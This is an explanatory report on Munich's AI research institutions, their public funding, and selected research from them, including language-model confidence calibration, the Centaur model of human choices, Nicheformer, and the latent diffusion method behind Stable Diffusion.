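# Munich as an AI research hub: MCML, TUM, LMU and Helmholtz Munich

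## Which institutions do AI research in Munich, and what did public money add?

Munich, the capital of Bavaria, is one of Germany's main centres of academic research on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that research takes place at two state universities, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU), and at Helmholtz Munich, a health research centre just outside the city. Many of their research groups belong to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which TUM and LMU run together. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

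Two public programmes have expanded AI research in Munich since 2018. The federal government funded MCML through its AI strategy, and Bavaria now pays half of MCML's budget. Bavaria also paid for new AI professorships across the state through its Hightech Agenda, a research and technology investment programme that began in 2019.

### The universities and Helmholtz Munich

TUM, founded in 1868, concentrates on engineering, the natural sciences, computer science and medicine. Its AI research areas include computer vision, medical imaging and robotics, and it has a separate robotics institute, the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence. LMU, founded in 1472, covers nearly the full range of academic subjects, so its AI researchers also work in statistics, linguistics and philosophy.

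Both universities get their basic funding from the Bavarian science ministry. That ministry does not normally single out disciplines or projects for support, according to *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* (2025), the state digital ministry's written answer to a member of the Bavarian parliament. Professors therefore compete for third-party funding from federal and European grant programmes, foundations and companies. One example is Facebook's funding of TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2019.

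Bavarian universities took in €1.6 billion of third-party funding in 2023, according to *Der Bayerische Oberste Rechnungshof legt Jahresbericht 2026 vor* (2026), the state audit office's summary of its annual report. The auditors criticised LMU's bookkeeping. At the end of 2024, LMU showed €500 million in claims on outside funders, and the commitments the auditors checked contained so many booking errors that the state's assets looked larger than they were. LMU had already announced a review.

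Helmholtz Munich belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. The federal government and Bavaria own it as a non-profit company, and the federal government pays about 90% of its basic funding. It studies diabetes, lung disease, environmental health and related computational biology. It has almost no students of its own and awards no degrees, so it depends on the universities for doctoral candidates.

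Joint appointments link the three institutions. A university and a research centre jointly recruit a researcher, who holds a chair at the university and leads an institute or group at the centre. Julia Schnabel, who works on machine learning for medical images, has a chair at TUM and directs an institute at Helmholtz Munich. MCML's member list, *Research Groups*, also lists her as a core principal investigator (a researcher, usually a professor, who leads a research group). TUM, Helmholtz Munich and MCML can therefore all count a paper from her group as their own.

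### How MCML became a permanent centre

MCML dates its founding to August 2018, according to TUM's *Munich Center for Machine Learning*. That October, the federal research ministry (called BMBF until 2025 and BMFTR since) announced money for machine-learning centres at four locations, including Munich. The early grants were modest and fixed-term. The Bernstein Network's *Competence Centers for Machine Learning in Tübingen and Berlin* (2018) put them at about €6.6 million over four years for Tübingen and €8.5 million for Berlin.

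MCML was founded in 2018, but the group of six national centres formed later, when the ministry brought the machine-learning sites together with older institutions. TUM and LMU both conflate these stages by describing MCML as founded in 2018 "as one of six". According to *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, a set of profiles from 2022, Berlin's new site merged with a big-data centre that the ministry had supported since 2014. A centre in Dresden and Leipzig with a similar big-data background joined the group. The sixth member, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), is a public-private partnership dating from 1988. It is far larger than the rest, with about 1,480 people and a turnover of €76.3 million in 2021.

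| National AI competence centre | Main locations | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| MCML | Munich | Machine-learning site of 2018 |
| Tübingen AI Center | Tübingen | Machine-learning site of 2018 |
| BIFOLD | Berlin | Merger of a machine-learning site of 2018 and a big-data centre |
| Lamarr Institute | Dortmund, Bonn, Sankt Augustin | Machine-learning site of 2018, under a new name since 2022 |
| ScaDS.AI | Dresden, Leipzig | Big-data centre |
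| DFKI | Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and others | Public-private partnership from 1988 |

In November 2020, the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where the federal and state governments agree on shared research spending, set the terms for permanent funding. According to the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), the five university-based centres would move from project grants to permanent support if they passed a scientific review. The federal government would provide up to €50 million a year in total, with a ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million for each centre, and each centre's home state would match the federal money euro for euro. DFKI remained under a separate arrangement.

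An international panel reviewed the five centres in 2021, and all passed. Permanent funding began on 1 July 2022, as TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* (2022) records, half a year later than the GWK had planned. MCML's share is €19.6 million a year, according to TUM's *Big coup for AI research in Munich* (2022). At the agreed 50:50 split, that is €9.8 million each from the federal government and Bavaria.

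Annual funding also rose sharply when it became permanent. Tübingen's first grant averaged about €1.65 million a year. From July 2022 its centre received just under €20 million a year, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a release from Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (MWK). Munich's funding probably rose on a similar scale, since it was part of the same first round and ended up with almost the same budget.

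The universities celebrated the decision. LMU's *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022) quotes its president at the time, Bernd Huber, on the "outstanding quality" of the centre. But five centres passed the same review, and Munich's €19.6 million is almost exactly an equal share of the €100 million available to them.

### What MCML gives its members

MCML divides its research into three areas:

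- the mathematical, statistical and computational foundations of machine learning, including ways to explain how a model reaches a decision;
- perception, vision and natural language processing, which cover the extraction of information from images and text;
- machine learning for particular fields, such as medicine, biology, physics, the geosciences, the social sciences and the humanities.

Three professors direct the centre: Bernd Bischl, who holds LMU's chair of statistical learning and data science; Thomas Seidl, who holds LMU's chair of database systems and data mining; and Daniel Cremers, who holds TUM's chair of computer vision and artificial intelligence. In 2022 the centre had a fourth spokesperson, Laura Leal-Taixé of TUM.

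A group that joins MCML stays where it is, and its leader keeps the university post while becoming a core or collaborating principal investigator. The most tangible benefit is doctoral staff. MCML runs one yearly call for all participating groups, and applicants and professors choose each other. The latest, *Call for Fully Funded PhD Positions 2027*, closes on 7 December 2026. Interviews run until February, and positions start in July. Successful candidates receive a full salary on the public-sector scale for three years and have offices at LMU or TUM.

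MCML can give younger researchers more independence than an ordinary postdoctoral job. Its junior research groups give a postdoc or junior professor a team for three years. Current groups work on subjects including the ethics of AI, human-centred language processing and egocentric vision (the analysis of video filmed from the wearer's point of view). The Thomas Bayes fellowships are fixed-term full professorships. Of the positions at MCML, these are the least likely to exist without it, because the centre creates them, whereas most of its senior members already had chairs when they joined.

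Membership has grown quickly, from more than 50 research groups in July 2022, according to TUM and LMU, to nearly 90 principal investigators by November 2026. If MCML's budget is still €19.6 million, dividing it equally would give each investigator about €220,000 a year, enough for two or three doctoral researchers. MCML does not divide its money equally, and it funds junior groups, fellowships and central staff first. Even so, the sum is a useful addition to a professor's resources, though well short of the cost of running a whole group.

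### Why the paper counts overstate the centre's effect

MCML (2026) reported that its researchers had 110 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It listed 94 under the main track and 16 under workshops, where papers are usually shorter or more preliminary. At least one of the 94 was actually in the conference's separate Evaluations and Datasets Track.

This is a large number for a single conference and good evidence that Munich has many productive machine-learning groups, but it is much weaker evidence of what MCML adds. MCML defines its statistics to cover its members' scientific publications, and nearly all senior members are university professors with their own students, grants and laboratories. They published at such conferences before they joined and would continue to if the centre closed. When an established professor becomes a member, the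 total rises even if nobody in Munich writes an additional paper. The increase from some 50 groups to nearly 90 principal investigators must therefore account for part of any growth in MCML's output since 2022.

Co-authorship inflates the figure further. One of the 110 papers, *Shaping Useful Noise*, has four authors: Stefanie Jegelka of TUM, Ching Lam Choi, and Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) professors Antonio Torralba and Phillip Isola. It counts as one full paper for MCML, and MIT can count it the same way.

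A fair estimate of the centre's own effect would need to compare the same groups before and after they joined, or members with similar professors elsewhere who had no such centre. Comparing MCML with the other national centres would instead show whether Munich does more with the same money. Tübingen is the natural choice for that comparison because its public grant is nearly identical, but its resources still differ because it also had the prospect of a private gift of €100 million from the Hector Foundation for a neighbouring institute. The size figures for Berlin and Munich aren't directly comparable, since Berlin's centre reported a little over 70 researchers in 2022 and Munich more than 50 research groups. ETH Zurich is an obvious rival, but it is outside the German scheme.

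### The Hightech Agenda's AI professorships

Bavaria's prime minister, Markus Söder, announced the Hightech Agenda on 10 October 2019. The state government lists its four parts as support for AI and other advanced technology, a building and renovation programme, a reform of university law, and help for small and medium-sized firms. The agenda promised 1,000 new professorships and 13,000 new student places across all subjects.

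One hundred of the professorships were for AI, at a planned cost of €600 million over several years. The state assigned half of them to four cities. According to the trade fair Hannover Messe, Munich received 22, Würzburg and Ingolstadt ten each, and Erlangen eight. Each city also got a theme, which in Munich was robotics and machine intelligence. *Node institutions*, from the university of applied sciences in Würzburg and Schweinfurt (THWS), lists the other themes as data science in Würzburg, health in Erlangen and mobility in Ingolstadt.

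Universities all over Bavaria competed for the other 50 professorships. An expert commission under Peter Strohschneider, a former president of the German Research Foundation, chose the winners, and most of the successful bids linked professorships at several universities. The results were announced in May 2020. Twelve universities of applied sciences were among the winners, according to the press release *Zwölf bayerische HAWs erfolgreich im KI-Wettbewerb im Rahmen der Hightech Agenda Bayern* (2020). Winning projects included automated driving in Landshut and sensor-based care in Deggendorf. The Hightech Agenda covered the whole state and assigned 22 of the 100 professorships to Munich.

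TUM received 14 professorships, two of them in research groups that span several sites, according to TUM's *State of Bavaria raises AI research to new heights*. If those two came from the competition and the other twelve from Munich's allocation of 22, ten would have remained for LMU and the city's other universities. The figure of ten is an inference from the two totals.

Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician who moved from Berlin to LMU in 2020, holds one of the new posts, the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. Not every prominent researcher who arrived in those years came through the programme. Jegelka came to TUM from MIT on an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a federally funded award for recruiting researchers from abroad.

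By the science ministry's count, universities had completed 78% of the appointment procedures for the AI professorships by late 2023, four years after Söder's announcement, compared with 70% for the Hightech Agenda as a whole. Of the people they appointed, 70% had previously worked outside Bavaria and about 44% outside Germany. These figures are the best evidence that the programme brought in new researchers and not just relabelled existing ones.

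The federal government had also promised 100 AI professorships, which are easy to confuse with Bavaria's 100. *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (Huber, Huth and Alsabah, 2020), a paper for the digital industry association Bitkom, treats the two sets as separate. The federal professorships were set up more slowly. In March 2022 an engineering association's magazine, VDE dialog (2022), reported that the university-based competence centres had set up only 15 of them, mainly in Munich and Tübingen. The centres could not advertise posts until their permanent funding arrived, and the richer states of Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had an advantage. Katharina Morik, who led the Rhine-Ruhr centre, complained in the same article that Germany had far too few professors who develop AI methods instead of only applying them.

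Later official material gives Bavaria's own total as about 130. The digital ministry gave the exact number as 134 in an answer of December 2025 but did not explain the increase. A likely source is Hightech Agenda Plus, an extension the state government added in 2020. The cabinet also approved 100 more AI research posts in February 2024, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung* (2024), but these need not include any professorships.

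That 2024 package also included money for AI computing, which was needed partly as a result of the hiring. Researchers had repeatedly warned the science ministry that university computers were reaching their limits because the Hightech Agenda had increased the number of people using AI methods, other disciplines had adopted them, and the programs themselves needed more computing power.

### Criticism of the programme, and the money since 2025

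Florian von Brunn, a Social Democratic member of the state parliament, asked how much Bavaria spent on AI research and what share went to AI safety. He cited a benchmark of one third, which he attributed to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The digital ministry replied in December 2025 that the science ministry had invested about €360 million in the Hightech Agenda's AI measures from 2020 to 2025. The economics ministry had spent a further €154.3 million from 2020 to 2024 on AI at research institutes outside the universities. Neither ministry could say how much of this had gone to safety.

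The government also said that it had not steered any of the 134 professorships towards safety, because academic freedom lets universities choose the subject of each chair. This is sound for individual chairs, but the state did choose broader subjects when it favoured AI over other disciplines and assigned mobility to Ingolstadt and health to Erlangen. It could have assigned safety to one site in the same way. Von Brunn also asked whether the state planned a centre for trustworthy AI alongside MCML. The ministry grouped this question with several about who would enforce the EU's AI Act, and said that it could give no final answer on responsibilities while the federal law was still being prepared.

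In March 2026 the audit office criticised a building programme under Hightech Agenda Plus. The state had planned 20 modular university buildings within two years for €185 million, using simplified procedures that were meant to save time and money. The auditors found that the programme missed its deadlines and saved no money. The buildings cost more than comparable state construction, even though they were temporary. The auditors recommended evaluating the programme before the state tries anything similar again.

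The size of the whole programme is in dispute. In June 2026 Claudia Köhler, a Green member of parliament, confronted the government with four different totals. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.06.2026* (2026) records her question and the reply. Söder had spoken of €7 billion at the inauguration of the Blue Lion supercomputer and of "around" €6 billion in parliament. The programme's website gave €5.5 billion, and the state budgets from 2020 to 2027 added up to €5.17 billion.

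The science ministry answered that the figures cover different periods. The website's total runs to 2027, when the current funding agreement with the universities ends, while the higher totals include projected spending to the end of the parliamentary term or the decade. That would explain Söder's numbers, but it would also make them forecasts of money that parliament has not yet approved. It does not explain why the website and the budgets, which both run to 2027, differ by about €330 million. The ministry added that none of the totals include another €1 billion for science and research in the current two-year budget, intended to support the Hightech Agenda's aims through infrastructure investment.

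## What have researchers at MCML and Helmholtz Munich found?

Researchers at TUM and MCML recently developed a way to train language models to state how sure they are. Researchers at Helmholtz Munich recently built two models, one that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments and one of cells and their surroundings.

### Training a language model to state its confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. Asking for a confidence score helps little, because most models report 8 out of 10 or more almost regardless of the question. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

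In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues directly trained language models to express uncertainty. All seven authors list TUM as an affiliation, and six also list MCML. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to MCML's *Teaching Language Models to Express Uncertainty* (2026).

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts to increase its reward. The model first answers a question, and a simple program checks the answer against a list of accepted ones. With the answer fixed, the model then rates its confidence in that answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right, so training changes the confidence scores and should not change the answers.

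The reward is a logarithmic score. If the model states a probability *p* of being right, it receives log(*p*) when the answer is right and log(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. For an answer whose true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is:

*q* · log(*p*) + (1 − *q*) · log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* equals *q*. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average score of −0.61 with natural logarithms, while stating 95% gives −0.93. Stating 95% scores slightly better when the answer is right (−0.05 instead of −0.36), but far worse when it is wrong (−3.00 instead of −1.20). Stating too low a figure also reduces the average score, to −0.69 for 50%.

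A simpler reward would add *p* points for a right answer and subtract *p* points for a wrong one, where *p* is the model's stated confidence. But an answer with a 70% chance of being right would then earn 0.4 × *p* on average, so the model would score highest by claiming certainty. The logarithm prevents this because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches certainty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues capped the penalty and rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. Rescaling does not change which confidence earns the most, and the cap matters only near complete certainty.

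None of this requires knowing *q*. The training needs only a verdict of right or wrong on each answer. Many earlier methods first estimated how confident a model should be and then trained it to repeat the estimate, so errors in the estimate carried over to the model.

### How much the training helped

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They also measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

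| Method | Calibration error | Telling right from wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for its confidence | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Checking whether repeated answers agree | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| LACIE, which trains a model on a simulated listener's reactions | 0.120 | 0.720 | Not reported |
| A separate classifier that reads the model's internal states | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
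| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Rewarding Doubt cut the untrained model's calibration error by more than 90% without making its answers less accurate. The separate classifier was about equally well calibrated, and it had lower calibration error on each of four other small models. Rewarding Doubt separated right answers from wrong ones better on three of those four. It also needs no second program when used, because the model writes the confidence score itself.

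Results were weaker on harder or unfamiliar material. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers, training on that dataset reduced a model's calibration error from 0.532 to 0.082, but its score for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers only reached 0.695. The researchers also tested the model trained on TriviaQA on other kinds of questions. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, its calibration error was 0.115, down from 0.448 before training. On common-sense questions, the error did not fall (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although the model got better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. MCML highlights better calibration on tasks outside the training data, which is true of the medical questions but not of the common-sense ones.

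Calibration also doesn't correct wrong answers, and the trained model still got more than a third of the TriviaQA questions wrong. A model that gave every answer 63% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on that test but useless for deciding which answers to check. The method needs questions with known answers, so it doesn't directly help where nobody can judge the result. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

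### Centaur, a model of people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, the first and last authors, worked at Helmholtz Munich's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The project was international, and 17 of the 40 authors on the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), list Helmholtz Munich as an affiliation. Binz now heads a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, according to the institute's interview *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*.

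The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same Meta family. They rewrote the data from 160 published experiments as text by hand and called the collection Psych-101. It covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in tasks such as picking between slot machines with unknown payouts or memorising lists of words. Each transcript follows one participant through a whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback.

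Training left the original Llama unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the total. The model learned only from the participants' responses, not from the surrounding text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

To test Centaur, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They used the same logarithmic score as in the calibration work, but reversed its sign, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 on these participants, which corresponds to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%. The specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56, or about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments compared.

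The team then tried experiments that were not in the training data. One was a new version of an experiment in which participants flew spaceships to planets in search of treasure, with magic carpets in place of the spaceships. Another added a third option to a game that had two. The last tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of Psych-101, using questions based on the US law school admission test.

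| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The most impressive-looking result, in the third row, partly reflects a weak comparison model. The psychological model had to use settings fitted to the two-option game, and it barely beat the 1.10 that random guessing among three options would score. The comparison with plain Llama is more informative, and Centaur did better than Llama in every test.

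Centaur could also play some games by itself, without being given a person's earlier moves. In one slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. Based on results like this, its developers suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting participants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) tested it in that role and found that its simulated behaviour diverged from human data. Predicting a person's next choice is easier because the model is given all the earlier choices.

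### Does Centaur explain anything?

The *Nature* paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues rejected this claim in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They value Psych-101 as a dataset, but argue that successful predictions need not explain anything and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind. In their tests, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. These figures come from *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story in the journal *Science*.

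Binz largely accepts the point about theory. When The New York Times (2025) asked him whether the system pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied, "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box." He hopes it can instead serve as a benchmark for new theories.

The *Nature* paper gives one example of this. Participants had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that combines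 the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read and understand it.

So Centaur can help researchers find an explanation, even though it isn't one itself. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) took this further by having AI agents develop theories from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers checked the theories against ten experiments on people and concluded that theories built this way can generalise to humans.

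A second objection comes from Liu and Ding (2025), who concluded in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the data and does not truly understand instructions. They altered the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it did best. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. When they removed everything except the past choices, it still did better on two of the four.

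This is good evidence that Centaur does not follow instructions as a participant would, but weaker evidence that it predicts choices without understanding the task. In the transcripts with the false instruction to always press J, the person still sometimes pressed other keys, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction too. Deleting the instructions also leaves in most of what the person saw. And Centaur did best with the original text in every case, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

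Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these kinds of information more carefully. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data as Centaur and altered the prompts given to eight of them, across 27 experiments. They did not alter Centaur's own prompts. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague placeholders such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to beat guessing on average, though they could be on particular tasks. The below-chance result suggests that the odd prompts also misled the models, so the test may overstate the value of the missing details.

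Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. Size mattered much more on experiments outside the training data, where only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained one. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are in familiar types of experiment, which leaves room for theories to explain those choices. This is close to the benchmark role Binz described.

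Binz and his co-authors do not seem to have answered Liu and Ding in print. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that they had not replied to its questions about the newer research before publication. The team's follow-up paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), gives further evidence on new tasks, where Centaur's predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations on average, but it does not address the test with altered instructions.

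### Nicheformer, a model of cells in their surroundings

Fabian Theis, a co-author of the Centaur paper, leads computational biology research at Helmholtz Munich and is a professor at TUM. His group's Nicheformer applies language-model methods to cells. Alejandro Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues described it in *Nature Methods* in 2025.

Biologists can measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, but the usual technique breaks the tissue apart and loses each cell's location. Newer techniques record the location, but often measure fewer genes. The AI model Nicheformer was trained on human and mouse data of both kinds, with about 57 million cells from separated tissue and 53 million with known positions. It can use a ranking of a cell's genes by activity to predict the region of tissue the cell came from and the mix of cell types around it. Researchers can therefore estimate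 the surroundings of cells whose positions they never recorded.

The Nicheformer paper reports that the model outperformed other large cell models on these spatial tasks, as well as simpler statistical methods, including principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. Models trained only on separated cells did poorly, which supports the decision to include positions. But the group designed these tasks itself, and they suit a model trained on spatial data.

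Large cell models have a worse record at predicting how a cell responds when a gene is switched off or altered, a task that matters in medicine. Recent benchmarks suggest that they do not consistently beat simpler methods at this, according to *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026). That paper's own test model, built on scGPT, was good at distinguishing the effects of different genetic changes, but across all genes its predictions were further off than those of a baseline that always predicts the average altered cell. Nicheformer's main purpose is to predict a cell's surroundings, so these results do not count directly against it, but its success on spatial tasks is no evidence that it could predict the effect of a drug.

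### Research on AI safety

The MCML research closest to AI safety aims to make models reliable and understandable. *Rewarding Doubt*, from 2026, is a clear example because a system that reports its uncertainty can pass difficult cases to a person. Among other MCML members, Eyke Hüllermeier and his group at LMU study how to measure a model's uncertainty, and Zeynep Akata, who works at TUM and Helmholtz Munich, studies how to explain the decisions of image-recognition models.

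Companies and researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people. In their 2026 follow-up to Centaur, Binz and colleagues, including researchers from Helmholtz Munich, TUM and LMU, tested models on data from about 208,000 participants. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour. The effect is small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, a later generation of the same Chinese model family. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. These results are a reason for caution about using an ordinary chatbot to simulate people when testing a policy or product.

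The paper calls this similarity to people "behavioral alignment". In AI safety, alignment usually means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check easily. Munich does not appear to have a sizeable group working on aligning advanced AI. Alignment is not one of MCML's three research areas, and Bavaria did not direct any of its AI professorships towards safety. The calibration work could contribute to alignment, but so far it has only used small models and questions with known answers.

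## How does latent diffusion work, and how much of Stable Diffusion came from Munich?

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, is the best-known AI system with roots in Munich. It uses a method called latent diffusion, which Björn Ommer's research group published in December 2021, shortly after Ommer moved from Heidelberg University to LMU. The group therefore probably developed much of the method in Heidelberg. Turning it into Stable Diffusion also required work by a researcher at the company Runway, training data from the non-profit LAION and computing power from the start-up Stability AI.

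### How latent diffusion makes an image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to images and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Earlier diffusion models usually worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Much of that computation went into details that people barely notice. The group instead compressed each image first and ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, called the latent.

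An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, compresses the image. The encoder turns an image into a small grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the grid back into an image. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions that look right as well as for matching each pixel, and another network is trained to detect patches that look fake. The decoder therefore learns to fill in plausible texture. In *Structures in the fog*, a 2023 LMU magazine portrait, Ommer gives the example of a meadow, where viewers don't care which way each blade of grass points.

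A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 in total. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and stores four values at each point. The latent therefore has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer than the image.

The next stage trains the diffusion network. A program takes an image's latent *z*, draws random noise *ε* of the same size and mixes the two:

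*zₜ* = *aₜ* · *z* + *bₜ* · *ε*

The step number *t* sets the mixture. As *t* rises, *aₜ* shrinks and *bₜ* grows, until almost nothing of the image is left. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the image's caption, and produces an estimate of the noise, *ε̂*. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average squared error:

average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*zₜ*, *t*, caption)‖²

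The program generated the noise itself, so the correct answer is always available. Once the network can estimate the noise, subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean latent. This guess is poor when the input is very noisy, so the model removes only part of the noise, makes a new estimate and repeats. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

The text influences every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word. The diffusion network then computes:

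softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

Here *Q* contains a query for each point in the latent, while *K* and *V* contain a key and a value for each word. The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each point's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the point receives the weighted average of the words' values. In a picture of a red bird on a branch, the points where the bird is forming can draw mostly on "red" and "bird".

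The paper's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters. The researchers measured its image quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The model scored 23.31, or 12.63 with guidance, which amplifies the difference between the network's estimates with and without the prompt. GLIDE, a rival diffusion model with 6 billion parameters, scored 12.24. Latent diffusion matched the quality of larger models with less computation but did not surpass it on this test.

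### How much to compress

To find the best degree of compression, Rombach and colleagues trained models on images whose sides they had shrunk by a factor of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each model had the same number of parameters and trained for the same number of steps on a single graphics processor.

Factors of 4 and 8 worked best. After two million training steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points lower than the pixel model's. Models with little or no compression learned slowly. The factor-32 model soon stopped improving because its encoder had already discarded too much. The experiment shows that compression produces good images sooner, but it doesn't show that compression raises the best possible quality, because the pixel model might have caught up with longer training.

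A second experiment, on filling in missing parts of photographs, measured how much time this saved. One pass through the training data took 20.7 hours with pixels and 7.0 hours with a factor-4 latent. After six passes, FID was 24.7 with pixels and 15.0 with the latent. The latent had 16 times fewer values, but training was only about three times faster, so Stable Diffusion's 48-fold reduction in values doesn't mean it runs 48 times faster.

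An earlier model, LSGM, had already run diffusion on compressed images, but it trained the autoencoder and the diffusion network together, which meant balancing accurate reconstruction against good generation. Ommer's group avoided this by training the autoencoder first and leaving it fixed. On a set of celebrity faces, their model's FID was 5.11, against 7.22 for LSGM. However, the diffusion network cannot recover what the autoencoder loses, and Ommer's group warns against using the method where pixel-level precision matters.

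### From Heidelberg to Munich

Ommer had been a professor at Heidelberg since 2009. He took up a new LMU chair in AI for computer vision and the digital humanities in autumn 2021, according to LMU's *Between art and ai* (2022).

His group's most important earlier work was VQGAN, which the Ommer Lab page *Prof. Dr. Björn Ommer* lists as a 2021 paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Like latent diffusion, VQGAN compressed images with an autoencoder, but it then used a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to generate the compressed image piece by piece. Transformers need far more computation as the number of pieces grows, so VQGAN had to compress heavily and lost detail. Latent diffusion reused the autoencoder design but replaced the transformer with a diffusion model, which could work with milder compression.

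The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* credits Heidelberg with both VQGAN and latent diffusion. The latent diffusion paper lists Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and Ommer under both LMU and a computing centre at Heidelberg University, and Patrick Esser under Runway, which makes AI tools for creative work. It acknowledges funding from the German Research Foundation and from the federal economics ministry, through a project on safe AI for automated driving, but not from any Bavarian programme.

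### Building and releasing Stable Diffusion

Esser and Rombach also led the development of Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. They trained it on Stability's cluster of 4,000 A100 graphics processors. The core training data came from a subset of LAION-5B, LAION's collection of images and captions from the internet. A program had filtered this subset for attractive pictures, using ratings from early testers. The announcement also mentions support from the research collective EleutherAI and ideas from Katherine Crowson, Stability's lead developer for generative AI.

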